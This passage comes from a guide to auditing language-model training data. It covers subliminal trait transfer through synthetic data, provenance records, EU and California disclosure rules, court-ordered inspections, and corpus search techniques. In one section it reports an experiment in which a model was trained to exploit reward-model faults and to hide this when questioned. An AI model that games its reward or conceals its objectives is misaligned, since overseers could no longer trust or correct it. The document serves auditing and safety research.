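Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for a teacher and student with identical starting weights, each taking one very small training step. Writing Δ for the change in a model's weights,

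Δ(student) · Δ(teacher) ≥ 0

This means the student's weights never move against the teacher's. Unless the product is exactly zero, the student also improves on the teacher's training objective, whatever data it uses to imitate the teacher. Real training takes many steps, so the theorem explains the effect but does not guarantee it.

The team's tests of different models mostly fit this account. Number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not reliably to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, did pass traits to each other. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same pattern for a skill. A student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated requests got better at counting letters when the teacher was good at it and both were built on the same model. A student from a different model family scored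 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%.

However, the teacher and student may not need to share a starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied what the two models had in common and found that transmission did not require the same initialisation, corpus, size or architecture. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can also pass between different models when the teacher's answers cover a wide range of topics. A shared base model makes transmission more likely, but an auditor should not dismiss the risk just because the synthetic data came from another model family.

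#### How robust the effect is

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the animal result in Qwen2.5-7B, with some differences in the size of the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their experiments with open models, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole network. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that LoRA is not required, but its experiments used base models, whereas Nief and colleagues used chat models. The disagreement is unresolved.

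The system prompt also made a large difference. In one setting, a student of a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. Its rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%. An auditor who tests with a different prompt from the developer's could miss the trait almost completely. Testing for related traits also helps, because Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

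#### Recording where synthetic data came from

If neither people nor models can find the trait in the text, an auditor needs to know which model wrote it. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations examine the provenance of models and data as well as behaviour. A useful record for each synthetic dataset would give the exact version of the model that produced it, any fine-tuning of that model, and the system prompt. Describing the owl dataset as ten thousand lists of numbers would be accurate, but an auditor could not assess the dataset from that description alone.

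Researchers are also working on ways to recover a trait when this record is missing. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* approximately reconstructs the teacher's trait from the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies it from the change in the student's weights. This requires access to the base model and the weights that fine-tuning added, but not to the data.

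### From experiments to released models

Pre-training is expensive, so the experiments that changed pre-training data used models with at most 13 billion weights. The experiments on larger commercial models, such as GPT-4o, changed only the fine-tuning data, which come late in training and are mixed with little other text. It is unclear whether 6,000 insecure programs scattered through trillions of tokens of pre-training text would have a similar effect.

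The behaviours tested are also simple. Researchers can easily measure a model's favourite animal, whether it outputs gibberish or which of two actions it chooses, but these results are weak evidence of how it would act over a long task. Betley and colleagues warn that their questions may not predict whether a model could cause harm in practice.

The experimenters also knew which data they had changed, whereas an auditor usually has to infer the data from the behaviour. Insecure code, bad medical advice and lists of numbers from a misaligned teacher model can all lead to misaligned answers.

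## Obtaining the data record and the access an audit needs

An auditor usually has to get the training data, or a record of it, from the developer. The developer may provide a searchable copy of the data, a form a few pages long, or nothing.

### What a usable record contains

A provenance record describes where the training data came from, how the developer changed them and when training used them.

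| Field | What the developer should record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Name and exact version of each dataset, or the websites and files behind it | Obtain the same text, or rule a source out |
| Collection date | When the developer or a supplier collected each document | Rule out texts that did not yet exist |
| Licence | Terms set by the original authors and by whoever compiled the dataset | Check whether the developer had permission |
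| Filters | The filtering code, and the documents it removed or a sample of them | See whose text the filters removed |
| Duplicates | The method for finding copies, and how many copies of each text remained | Pick out texts the model is more likely to have memorised |
| Mixing proportions | Each source's share of the training tokens, and how often training repeated it | Work out how often the model saw a pattern |
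| Order of use | The stage and training step for each batch | Match the data to checkpoints |
| Synthetic data | The exact model that wrote them, its fine-tuning and its system prompt | Test that model for traits it could pass on |
| Post-training data | Requests and answers together, preference pairs, and the rules for rewards | Look for the cause of behaviour that appears late in training |

Mixing proportions are easy to overlook, but they can change the answer to a simple question. Suppose "the nurse said" occurs 1,000 times in a developer's web pages, where "she" follows 90% of the time, and 100 times in its textbooks, where "she" follows 10% of the time. Over the whole pool, "she" follows in 910 of 1,100 cases, or 83%. Now suppose the developer trains on a random half of the web pages and repeats the textbooks five times:

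"she" after web pages: 0.9 × 500 = 450

"she" after textbooks: 0.1 × 500 = 50

(450 + 50) ÷ 1,000 = 50%

An auditor who counted the phrase in the pool would expect the model to associate it strongly with women, but the text used in training pushes the model towards an even split.

An auditor also needs to know what kinds of text a filter removed, because the overall percentage removed can hide differences between dialects. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a web corpus created at Google. One of its filters discarded every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. They estimated that this filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in White-aligned English.

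### Datasheets and machine-readable standards

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a standard form of documentation for datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They took the idea from the electronics industry, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. They answer in prose, which suits matters that need explanation, such as consent, but makes it hard to compare answers or detect missing ones with software.

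Later standards are machine-readable. The industry consortium MLCommons released one, Croissant, in 2024. It builds on the vocabulary that websites use to describe datasets to search engines, and adds a description of the files and their structure. An entry for a file can include a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which lets an auditor confirm that their copy matches the version described.

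A complete description of a dataset is only part of a training record, because developers can use the same dataset in different amounts for different models. SPDX 3.0, a 2024 standard for listing the components of software, can link a model to the datasets used to train it. But it does not require developers to record the proportions in which they mixed the datasets or the order in which they used them, so an auditor should also ask for the training run's configuration files.

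Many developers do not complete even basic documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey of Hugging Face models in which only 44.2% had a model card, the usual page of basic information.

### Missing and wrong licences

An auditor should not simply copy licence information from a hosting site. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly used for fine-tuning, back to their creators. On popular hosting sites, around 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the licences that the team could check were wrong. Many of the wrong labels were more permissive than the terms the creators had chosen. The team reduced the share with no known licence to about 30% by checking the original papers and repositories.

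Even the correct licence for a dataset may not cover the text inside it. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech & Video* (2024), from the same initiative, examined almost 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content carried restrictions on commercial use. A compiler can publish a collection of web articles under an open licence without the right to license the articles, so an auditor has to trace each licence back to the source.

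The date of collection also matters, because website owners change their terms. The initiative's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) followed 14,000 web domains that supply text to common training corpora. In one year, new restrictions on crawlers, the programs that download web pages automatically, closed off about 5% of the text in C4 and 28% of the text from its most important actively maintained sources. Whether a developer followed a site's instructions can therefore depend on when it collected the page.

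### The EU's public summaries

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. They must use a template from the AI Office, the European Commission's body for implementing the Act. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

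The template covers post-training as well as pre-training, but requires few numbers. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the AI Office for accepting broad ranges in place of a dataset's exact size and composition. For text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion, so one corpus in the middle range can be 10,000 times the size of another.

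#### A worked example

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what an auditor can learn from a completed form. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It names GPTBot as its crawler, so website owners know which program to block. It also names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data. An auditor worried about inherited traits could start by testing these models, but would not know what fine-tuning or system prompts OpenAI had used. OpenAI also used specialised internal and third-party models, which it does not name.

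OpenAI ticked "no" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on people's interactions with that model, but "yes" for interactions with its other services. It mentions ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, whose users can opt out. An auditor who read only the first answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had used no one's conversations.

The dates are also less useful than they look. In the section on crawling, OpenAI names only GPTBot but gives a collection period beginning in about March 2013. That is more than two years before the company was founded, so someone else must have collected the earliest material. OpenAI also states that "some data" were collected no later than 6 August 2026, which strictly leaves open when the rest were collected. If the cut-off were firm, an auditor could rule out memorisation of any text first published after it.

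OpenAI names only one public text dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages released in dated versions, and does not give the version. Where the template asks for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as legal resources and document-sharing services. An auditor cannot use this information to check for a particular book, count how often "she" follows "the nurse said", or find out what the filters removed.

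#### The quality of the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues developed a test with 242 items, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted by importance. In January 2026 they found no Article 53 summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and scored five documents from other developers. The document for Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, although Microsoft had not labelled it as an Article 53 summary.

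Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached, but they were not much better. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the same Dublin research group, reports typical grades of C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. Most developers used Common Crawl without giving the version, and none named the websites they crawled. The summaries were also hard to find, and some were several links away from the model's documentation.

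By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none. GPT-6 Astra's summary received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta had scored above C+ for transparency, while the French developer Pleias and a few others had reached A or A+.

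These grades measure how clearly and completely a developer filled in the template. Bria, which makes image generators, scored well partly because it reported using only licensed data, and the template requires relatively little detail about licensed data. The graders did not have the training data to check the answers against, so a high grade is not evidence that a summary is true.

#### Enforcement

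The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked more than 30 companies about their compliance with copyright rules. Some of these companies had not published the training-data form.

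The regulator can demand technical documents, access and evaluate a model, and order a company to make changes, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Outside auditors do not have these powers, but anyone can file a complaint with the AI Office about a suspected breach.

### High-risk systems and California's law

The AI Act has stricter data rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in health care or criminal justice. Article 10 requires their training, validation and testing data to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. It also requires developers to examine the data for possible biases. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as 高's article reports. Even then,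 the Act will not require developers to publish the data.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites, covering its sources and whether it includes personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how legislators weakened the bill after industry objections. They changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and accepted general ranges for the number of data points. The law's scope is still wide, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify someone else's model to check whether it applies to them too.

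PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic described their training data in general terms and gave no details of individual datasets. OpenAI listed publicly available data, data from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. It had described the data for two earlier models in almost the same words. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades AI developers on openness, scored that earlier description 0 for disclosing how the company acquired its data.

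AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any agency. Shen and colleagues expect California's attorney general to rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation.

### What auditors miss without weights and data

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the best direct test of whether access matters. The researchers gave a model a secret goal and asked teams to find it. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the automatic graders used in reinforcement learning, by exploiting their faults.

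The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about supposed faults, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of the faults and to conceal this when questioned. The model also exploited other faults that had appeared only in the documents.

Four teams had three days to investigate a model with a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective by combining searches of the data with unusual prompts and analysis of the network's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

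This is good evidence that an output-only audit can miss something important, but only one team worked under that restriction. The other three had both the weights and the data, so the experiment doesn't show how much each helped. Text search was also unusually effective because the documents described the reward models' faults in plain English, whereas a search of Cloud and colleagues' number lists would not have found the preference for owls.

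Casper and colleagues give several reasons to expect such failures. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so they may miss a rare one that triggers the behaviour. Auditors who have the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would affect the answer most, or fine-tune the model to bring out suppressed abilities. Faults are also hard to explain from outputs alone, which makes them harder to correct.

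In Goyal and colleagues' classifier experiment, extra queries helped more than access to the classifier's internals. This does not contradict the result of the Anthropic experiment, because Goyal's auditor already knew which gap to measure, while the Anthropic teams did not know what they were looking for.

Even access to the final weights may not be enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who test only the last checkpoint cannot catch problems that arise earlier in development.

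### Partial access to the data

A developer can give an auditor more than a summary without handing over the whole corpus. Shen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of partial access. A membership query lets someone check whether a given text is in the training data, and subset access gives them part of the data.

Membership queries could help an author find out whether a developer used a particular book, but Shen and colleagues note that no current policy requires developers to offer them. The answer depends on what counts as a match, because a search for exact wording would miss a translation, a paraphrase or a copy with scanning errors. An auditor should ask how the search works and test it with altered passages from a document known to be in the corpus.

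A subset is more useful for measuring bias, provided that the auditor or a random process chooses it. If a share p of the corpus has some property, the standard error of an estimate from n randomly chosen documents is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 10,000 documents and p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so the estimate will usually be within one point of the true share. The auditor should sample from the training mix, counting repeats, rather than from the pool. Even a good sample is nearly useless for finding rare documents, such as those planted in the poisoning experiment.

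### Why developers refuse

Developers who refuse to share their training data most often say that it is a trade secret. Opponents of AB 2013 argued that disclosure would harm competition, and in late 2025 xAI sued to block the law, arguing in part that it would force the company to give up trade secrets. The argument has some merit, because the choice and mixture of data affect a model's abilities, and a competitor who knew them could copy them. It is a weaker reason to refuse a confidential audit than to refuse publication.

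Privacy is another reason. A web corpus contains names, addresses and phone numbers, and users' conversations may be even more sensitive, so every copy made for an auditor adds to the risk of a leak. A developer can reduce that risk by letting the auditor search the data on the developer's computers and take away only counts and short extracts. Casper and colleagues likewise recommend secure research environments and legal agreements as alternatives to releasing a model's internals.

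Legal exposure may be a developer's strongest incentive to withhold information about its training data. Shen and colleagues point out that an honest disclosure can give copyright owners the evidence they need to sue, so a developer may rationally prefer to risk a penalty for non-compliance. The maximum penalty under AB 2013 is $2,500 per violation, while US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. An auditor can offer confidentiality, but a court may still order the developer to hand over the audit's findings.

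### Inspection by court order

Copyright owners who sue can sometimes get access that a developer would not give voluntarily. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors got permission to inspect the company's training data. Under a protocol from September 2024, their representatives had to inspect it at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, on a secured computer without an internet connection.

For a similar inspection in *The New York Times*'s case against OpenAI, the company provided two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) for searching its data. The news publishers' lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI engineers accidentally erased their results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but the folder structure and file names were lost. The lawyers said they could therefore no longer use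 the recovered files to show where the company had used the publishers' articles in building its models. An auditor working on a developer's computers should agree in advance on backups and on a separate log of the file and position of every match.

Shen and colleagues also warn that a lawyer may look only for exact strings of words and miss near-copies. Court inspection has a narrower purpose than an audit, since the parties look for evidence about the works in dispute, usually under confidentiality orders. It might establish that a novel was in the corpus without showing whether the model is biased against women.

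### Embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026, AI companies began to give some outside evaluators access similar to their own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced models. In November, OpenAI followed with agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, each agreement limited to a set scope.

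It is unclear whether any of these evaluators are allowed to search the training data. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material that it cannot publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. This suggests that METR may see some details of how the company trains its models, but "employee-like" access need not include every dataset, so METR may not be able to search the training data.

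The public may also be unable to check what embedded evaluators find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe the important redactions. The assessment concerned how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not bias or memorisation. An evaluator auditing for those would need an agreement that expressly covers searching the training mix, and the right to publish the resulting counts.

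### Matching access to claims

The rows below treat each kind of access separately, though an auditor may have several. When a claim relies on the developer's records or files, the auditor still has to check that training used the data they describe.

| Access | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model treats groups differently on the tested prompts, or reproduces a certain text | Which data caused this; that the model has no other biases or memorised texts |
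| Public summary | The developer reports using certain kinds of data, crawlers or synthetic sources | How common a pattern was; whether training included a particular document |
| Full provenance record, without the data | Which sources the developer reports using, in what amounts and when | What individual documents contained |
| Membership queries | The developer's search does or does not find a given text | That no paraphrase or translation was present |
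| Random sample of the training mix | Approximate frequency of common patterns, with a margin of error | That a rare document was absent |
| Final weights | The probability of any given text; whether fine-tuning brings out suppressed knowledge | When a behaviour arose, or which texts caused it |
| Complete training mix, in order | Exact counts, and when each text appeared in training | What the model learned from those texts |
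| Complete mix, weights and checkpoints | Whether a behaviour appeared after the model saw certain texts | That those texts caused it |
| All of these, plus the means to retrain | How the behaviour changes when certain data are removed | That a different seed or a larger model would give the same result |

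## Searching the training corpus

An auditor who obtains a complete training mix cannot read all of it. The training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open-data model, contains about 4.6 trillion tokens. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 29,000 years. The practical approach is to use software to count things across the whole corpus, and to read only the passages that produced the counts that look important.

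### Sampling, counting and reading

The first step is to read a sample from each source. A random sample of the whole corpus would mostly contain text from the largest sources. If one source supplies 0.1% of the documents, a random sample of 1,000 would include about one document from it. Taking 200 documents from every source avoids this, but the auditor then needs to weight each source by its share of the training mix when estimating overall figures.

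The auditor uses the sample to decide what to look for, then builds a searchable index, counts the relevant words or patterns, and reads a random selection of the matches.

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) examined ten corpora in this way. Its 22 analyses of the web corpus C4 took about 47 hours on a rented machine with 224 processors and cost about $443, not counting the search index. The check for duplicate documents took nine minutes.

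Auditors can use document lengths to decide which parts of a corpus to read. The lengths normally form a smooth curve, so a spike suggests text that a program generated or cut. Nearly 1% of the documents in The Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, were exactly 8,194 characters long because they came from a set of mathematics exercises cut to that length. In C4, researchers traced spikes to pages from a reverse phone-lookup site, each built around a different number. An auditor worried about personal data could start with those pages.

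Auditors should also search the corpus for the questions they plan to ask the model, since a model may do well on a test that was in its training data. Elazar and colleagues found every question from COPA, a reasoning test, in the RedPajama corpus. They found at most 0.6% of CrowS-Pairs, a common test of stereotypes, in any of the four corpora they checked.

### How an index counts any phrase

A table listing the count of every phrase would be far too large. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the five-token phrases alone would need 28 terabytes. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, used a suffix array instead. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, illustrate the idea with the word "banana":

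| Row in the sorted list | Text from this position onwards | Position in the word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | ana | 4 |
| 3 | anana | 2 |
| 4 | banana | 1 |
| 5 | na | 5 |
| 6 | nana | 3 |

To count "an", the software finds the first and last rows that begin with those letters. These are rows 2 and 3, so "an" occurs twice. Because the list is sorted, the software can check the middle row, discard the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeat. Finding each of the two rows takes about 41 steps in a list of 1.4 trillion rows, however long the phrase is.

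Infini-gram's index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its position in the list. The team built one for 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on a single machine, and counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average. Together, their indexes cover 5 trillion tokens from four corpora. An auditor can divide the count of "the nurse said she" by the count of "the nurse said" to get the ratio that pre-training pushes the model towards. But a search for "the nurse said she" will miss "the nurse said that she".

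In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to 44% of the text's size. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and estimate that 75 machines could have done it in 19 hours. Searches are slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds for a short phrase and up to 25 seconds for a 1,000-character string in their largest corpus. That is still fast enough for an auditor with a few hundred questions.

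### Linking an answer to matching training text

With an ordinary index, the auditor has to choose which phrase to search for. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that starts from a model's answer and searches the model's training data, including its post-training data, for the same wording.

1. The software finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and that it cannot extend in either direction. A stretch cannot continue past the end of a sentence.
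2. It multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten passages containing each stretch, picking them at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the user's prompt and the model's answer.

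The sorted list makes the first step fast. For each token in the answer, the software looks up the text from that token to the end of the answer. The corpus rarely contains all of that text, but the entries just before and after its place in the list are the most similar to it. The software compares the text with those two entries to find the longest match.

OLMoTrace's search took 4.46 seconds on average in a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens. In one case, it found that a line in the model's solution to a competition mathematics problem also appeared in the post-training data. An auditor would learn from this match at which stage of training the model had seen the line.

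Many matches are less informative. When a human rater scored documents from an early version of the tool for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, the first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The tool can also miss a source after small changes to the text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke up the match, and for snippets longer than 15 tokens, the true source usually no longer ranked first.

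Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a matching passage caused the model's answer. The model may have learned the same fact from many paraphrases that an exact search cannot find. Establishing cause takes other methods, such as training data attribution.

### Measuring an association

To find out whether a corpus links nurses with women, an auditor could count how often "nurse" appears near "she" and near "he". But a common word appears near everything more often. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

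PMI(x, y) = log₂[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x) is the share of text windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. A window might be a sentence or a fixed number of words. A PMI of 0 means the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and each additional bit doubles that rate.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 windows and "nurse" occurs in 1,000 of them.

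| | "she" | "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Windows containing the pronoun | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Windows expected to contain "nurse" as well | 50 | 60 |
| Windows that do | 200 | 30 |
| Actual ÷ expected | 4 | 0.5 |
| PMI | 2 | −1 |

The gap is 3 bits, so relative to chance, "nurse" appears with "she" 2³ = 8 times as often as with "he". The ratio of the raw counts, 200 to 30, is only 6.7 because it doesn't adjust for "he" being more common than "she" in this corpus.

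PMI is unreliable for rare words. If "farrier" occurs in two windows and one of them also contains "she", the PMI is log₂ 10, or 3.3, which is higher than for "nurse" but is based on a single window. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) therefore counts only pairs that occur together at least three times. A large audit can use a much higher minimum. If two words never occur together, the PMI is minus infinity, so the auditor needs to report the zero count separately or add a small number to every count.

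The result also depends on the word list and the size of the window searched. *SPAGBias* (2026) uses 15 words for each gender, including "aunt", "husband" and "herself", and counts within sentences. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* looks up to 40 words in either direction, then tests whether the associations it finds in the corpus correlate with bias in the model. A wide window catches a pronoun two sentences later, but it also catches more pronouns that refer to someone else.

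#### What the counts miss

PMI does not account for what a sentence means. "She is a surgeon, not a nurse" counts as a link between "she" and "nurse", and so does a quotation that the writer then mocks. In "the nurse told the patient that he could go home", the word "he" adds to the count for male nurses. The auditor should read some of the 200 windows with "she" and all 30 with "he", and note who each pronoun refers to.

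Reading the matches won't reveal people the corpus leaves out. If no text mentions nurses from a certain minority, perhaps because a filter removed the texts that did, there is nothing to count. To find such gaps, the auditor needs a list of groups, dialects or places to search for that comes from outside the corpus.

Results can also change with the method. Elazar and colleagues used software to rate the sentiment of sentences that mentioned different groups. Sentences about most groups were neutral or slightly positive, but those that paired a term such as "black" with a word for a person were more negative in every corpus they tested. An earlier analysis of The Pile had found slightly negative results for most groups. Elazar and colleagues think the results differ because the earlier analysis rated only the words that most often appeared near each term, not whole sentences.

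A strong association in the corpus is a reason to test the model, but it does not prove that those texts caused its behaviour. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that the gender balance of occupations in the output of OLMo 7B, a base model, correlated strongly with the balance in a sample of its corpus. Counts from the training data explained much less of the behaviour of a later model, OLMo 3. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) prompted OLMo 3 to write stories about people of unspecified gender, and found that each stage of post-training made the model more likely to make these characters women. The supervised fine-tuning data had a surplus of female words of only 7.7%, which is too small to explain the shift, according to the paper.

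### Finding duplicates

Duplicates matter to an audit for memorisation because models are more likely to memorise repeated text. The simplest check computes a checksum, or hash, of each document's full text and looks for matches. It finds only exact copies, because changing a single comma changes the hash. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama had at least one exact copy. The share was 66% in The Pile, partly because its creators had repeated some sources on purpose.

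A suffix array can be used to find repeated passages inside documents that otherwise differ. Two copies of a passage end up next to each other in the sorted list, so software can find them by comparing neighbours. Lee and colleagues looked for repeats of at least 50 tokens. These made up 7.18% of the tokens in C4, although its creators had already tried to remove duplicates. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times.

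This search still misses many pages made from templates. Lee and colleagues give the example of two flight advertisements that name different countries, airports and months but otherwise have the same wording. These differences interrupt each match before it reaches 50 tokens.

#### Comparing documents that are almost the same

To find near duplicates, software usually divides each document into overlapping sequences of a few words. It then calculates the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either one. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparing every pair in a collection of just 3 million web pages took five days.

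MinHash is a quick way to estimate the Jaccard similarity of two documents. A hash function gives each word sequence in a document a number, and the software keeps only the lowest. The probability that two documents have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity. The software repeats this with many hash functions, and the lowest numbers form the document's signature. The share of numbers that match between two signatures is the estimate.

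To avoid comparing all the signatures, the software cuts them into bands and compares only documents that match completely in at least one band. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 numbers. If two documents have a similarity of s, the probability that the software will compare them is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

In one MinHash configuration, the chance of flagging two documents as possible near duplicates is 99.5% if their similarity is 0.8, 30% if it is 0.7 and 0.04% if it is 0.5. In a test by Bore and colleagues, a standard MinHash system took two hours and found 92% of the near duplicates found by a comparison that took five days. The other methods they tried found between 51% and 82%.

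Near duplicates can also escape because of the threshold. The creators of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama, used sequences of 13 words and removed documents with a similarity above 0.8. Suppose two 100-word documents differ by one word near the middle. Each has 88 sequences, and 13 of them contain the word that differs:

shared sequences: 88 − 13 = 75

different sequences in both: 75 + 13 + 13 = 101

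similarity: 75 ÷ 101 = 0.74

The filter would keep both documents, even though 99 of their 100 words are the same.

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) looked for near duplicates remaining in SlimPajama. The study chose 100 passages that each appeared verbatim about 1,000 times, scanned 5% of the corpus for altered copies and scaled up the results. On average, each passage had about 4,000 more copies within 14 edits, and more than 20,000 within 50. Some of these came from a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow almost the same template. Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 altered copies of each passage within 20 edits. Near copies also contribute to memorisation, so an auditor who reports that a text occurs once should say how many changed words the search allowed.

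Looser searches produce false matches. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that SimHash, another hashing method, wrongly paired long documents, which tend to share much of their vocabulary. The auditor should read a sample of the pairs before relying on the total number of matches.

### Searching for personal data and offensive text

Email addresses and phone numbers have regular formats, so software can search for them with patterns called regular expressions. Subramani and colleagues have published a set of these patterns and the code to run them. Some matches are false, because many other numbers look like phone numbers. Elazar and colleagues checked up to 100 matches from each corpus by hand and used the share that were correct to estimate the real total.

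| Corpus | Phone-number matches | Correct in the hand check | Estimated phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| mC4-en (web pages) | 6.2 billion | 66% | 4.1 billion |
| RedPajama (mixed sources) | 75 million | 94% | 70 million |
| C4 (web pages) | 21 million | 92% | 20 million |
| The Stack (computer code) | 505 million | 9% | 45 million |
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | 15 million | 7% | 1 million |

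Without the hand check, The Stack would seem to contain nearly seven times as many phone numbers as RedPajama, when it probably contains fewer. The check does not measure how many phone numbers the pattern missed. To estimate that, an auditor could mark every phone number in a random sample of documents and count how many the pattern finds. Some of the numbers belong to companies or government offices.

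A sentence that reveals someone's illness has no fixed format. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that few researchers have searched whole corpora for sensitive information of this kind. A good index also makes private details easier for anyone to find, so the auditor should restrict access to it.

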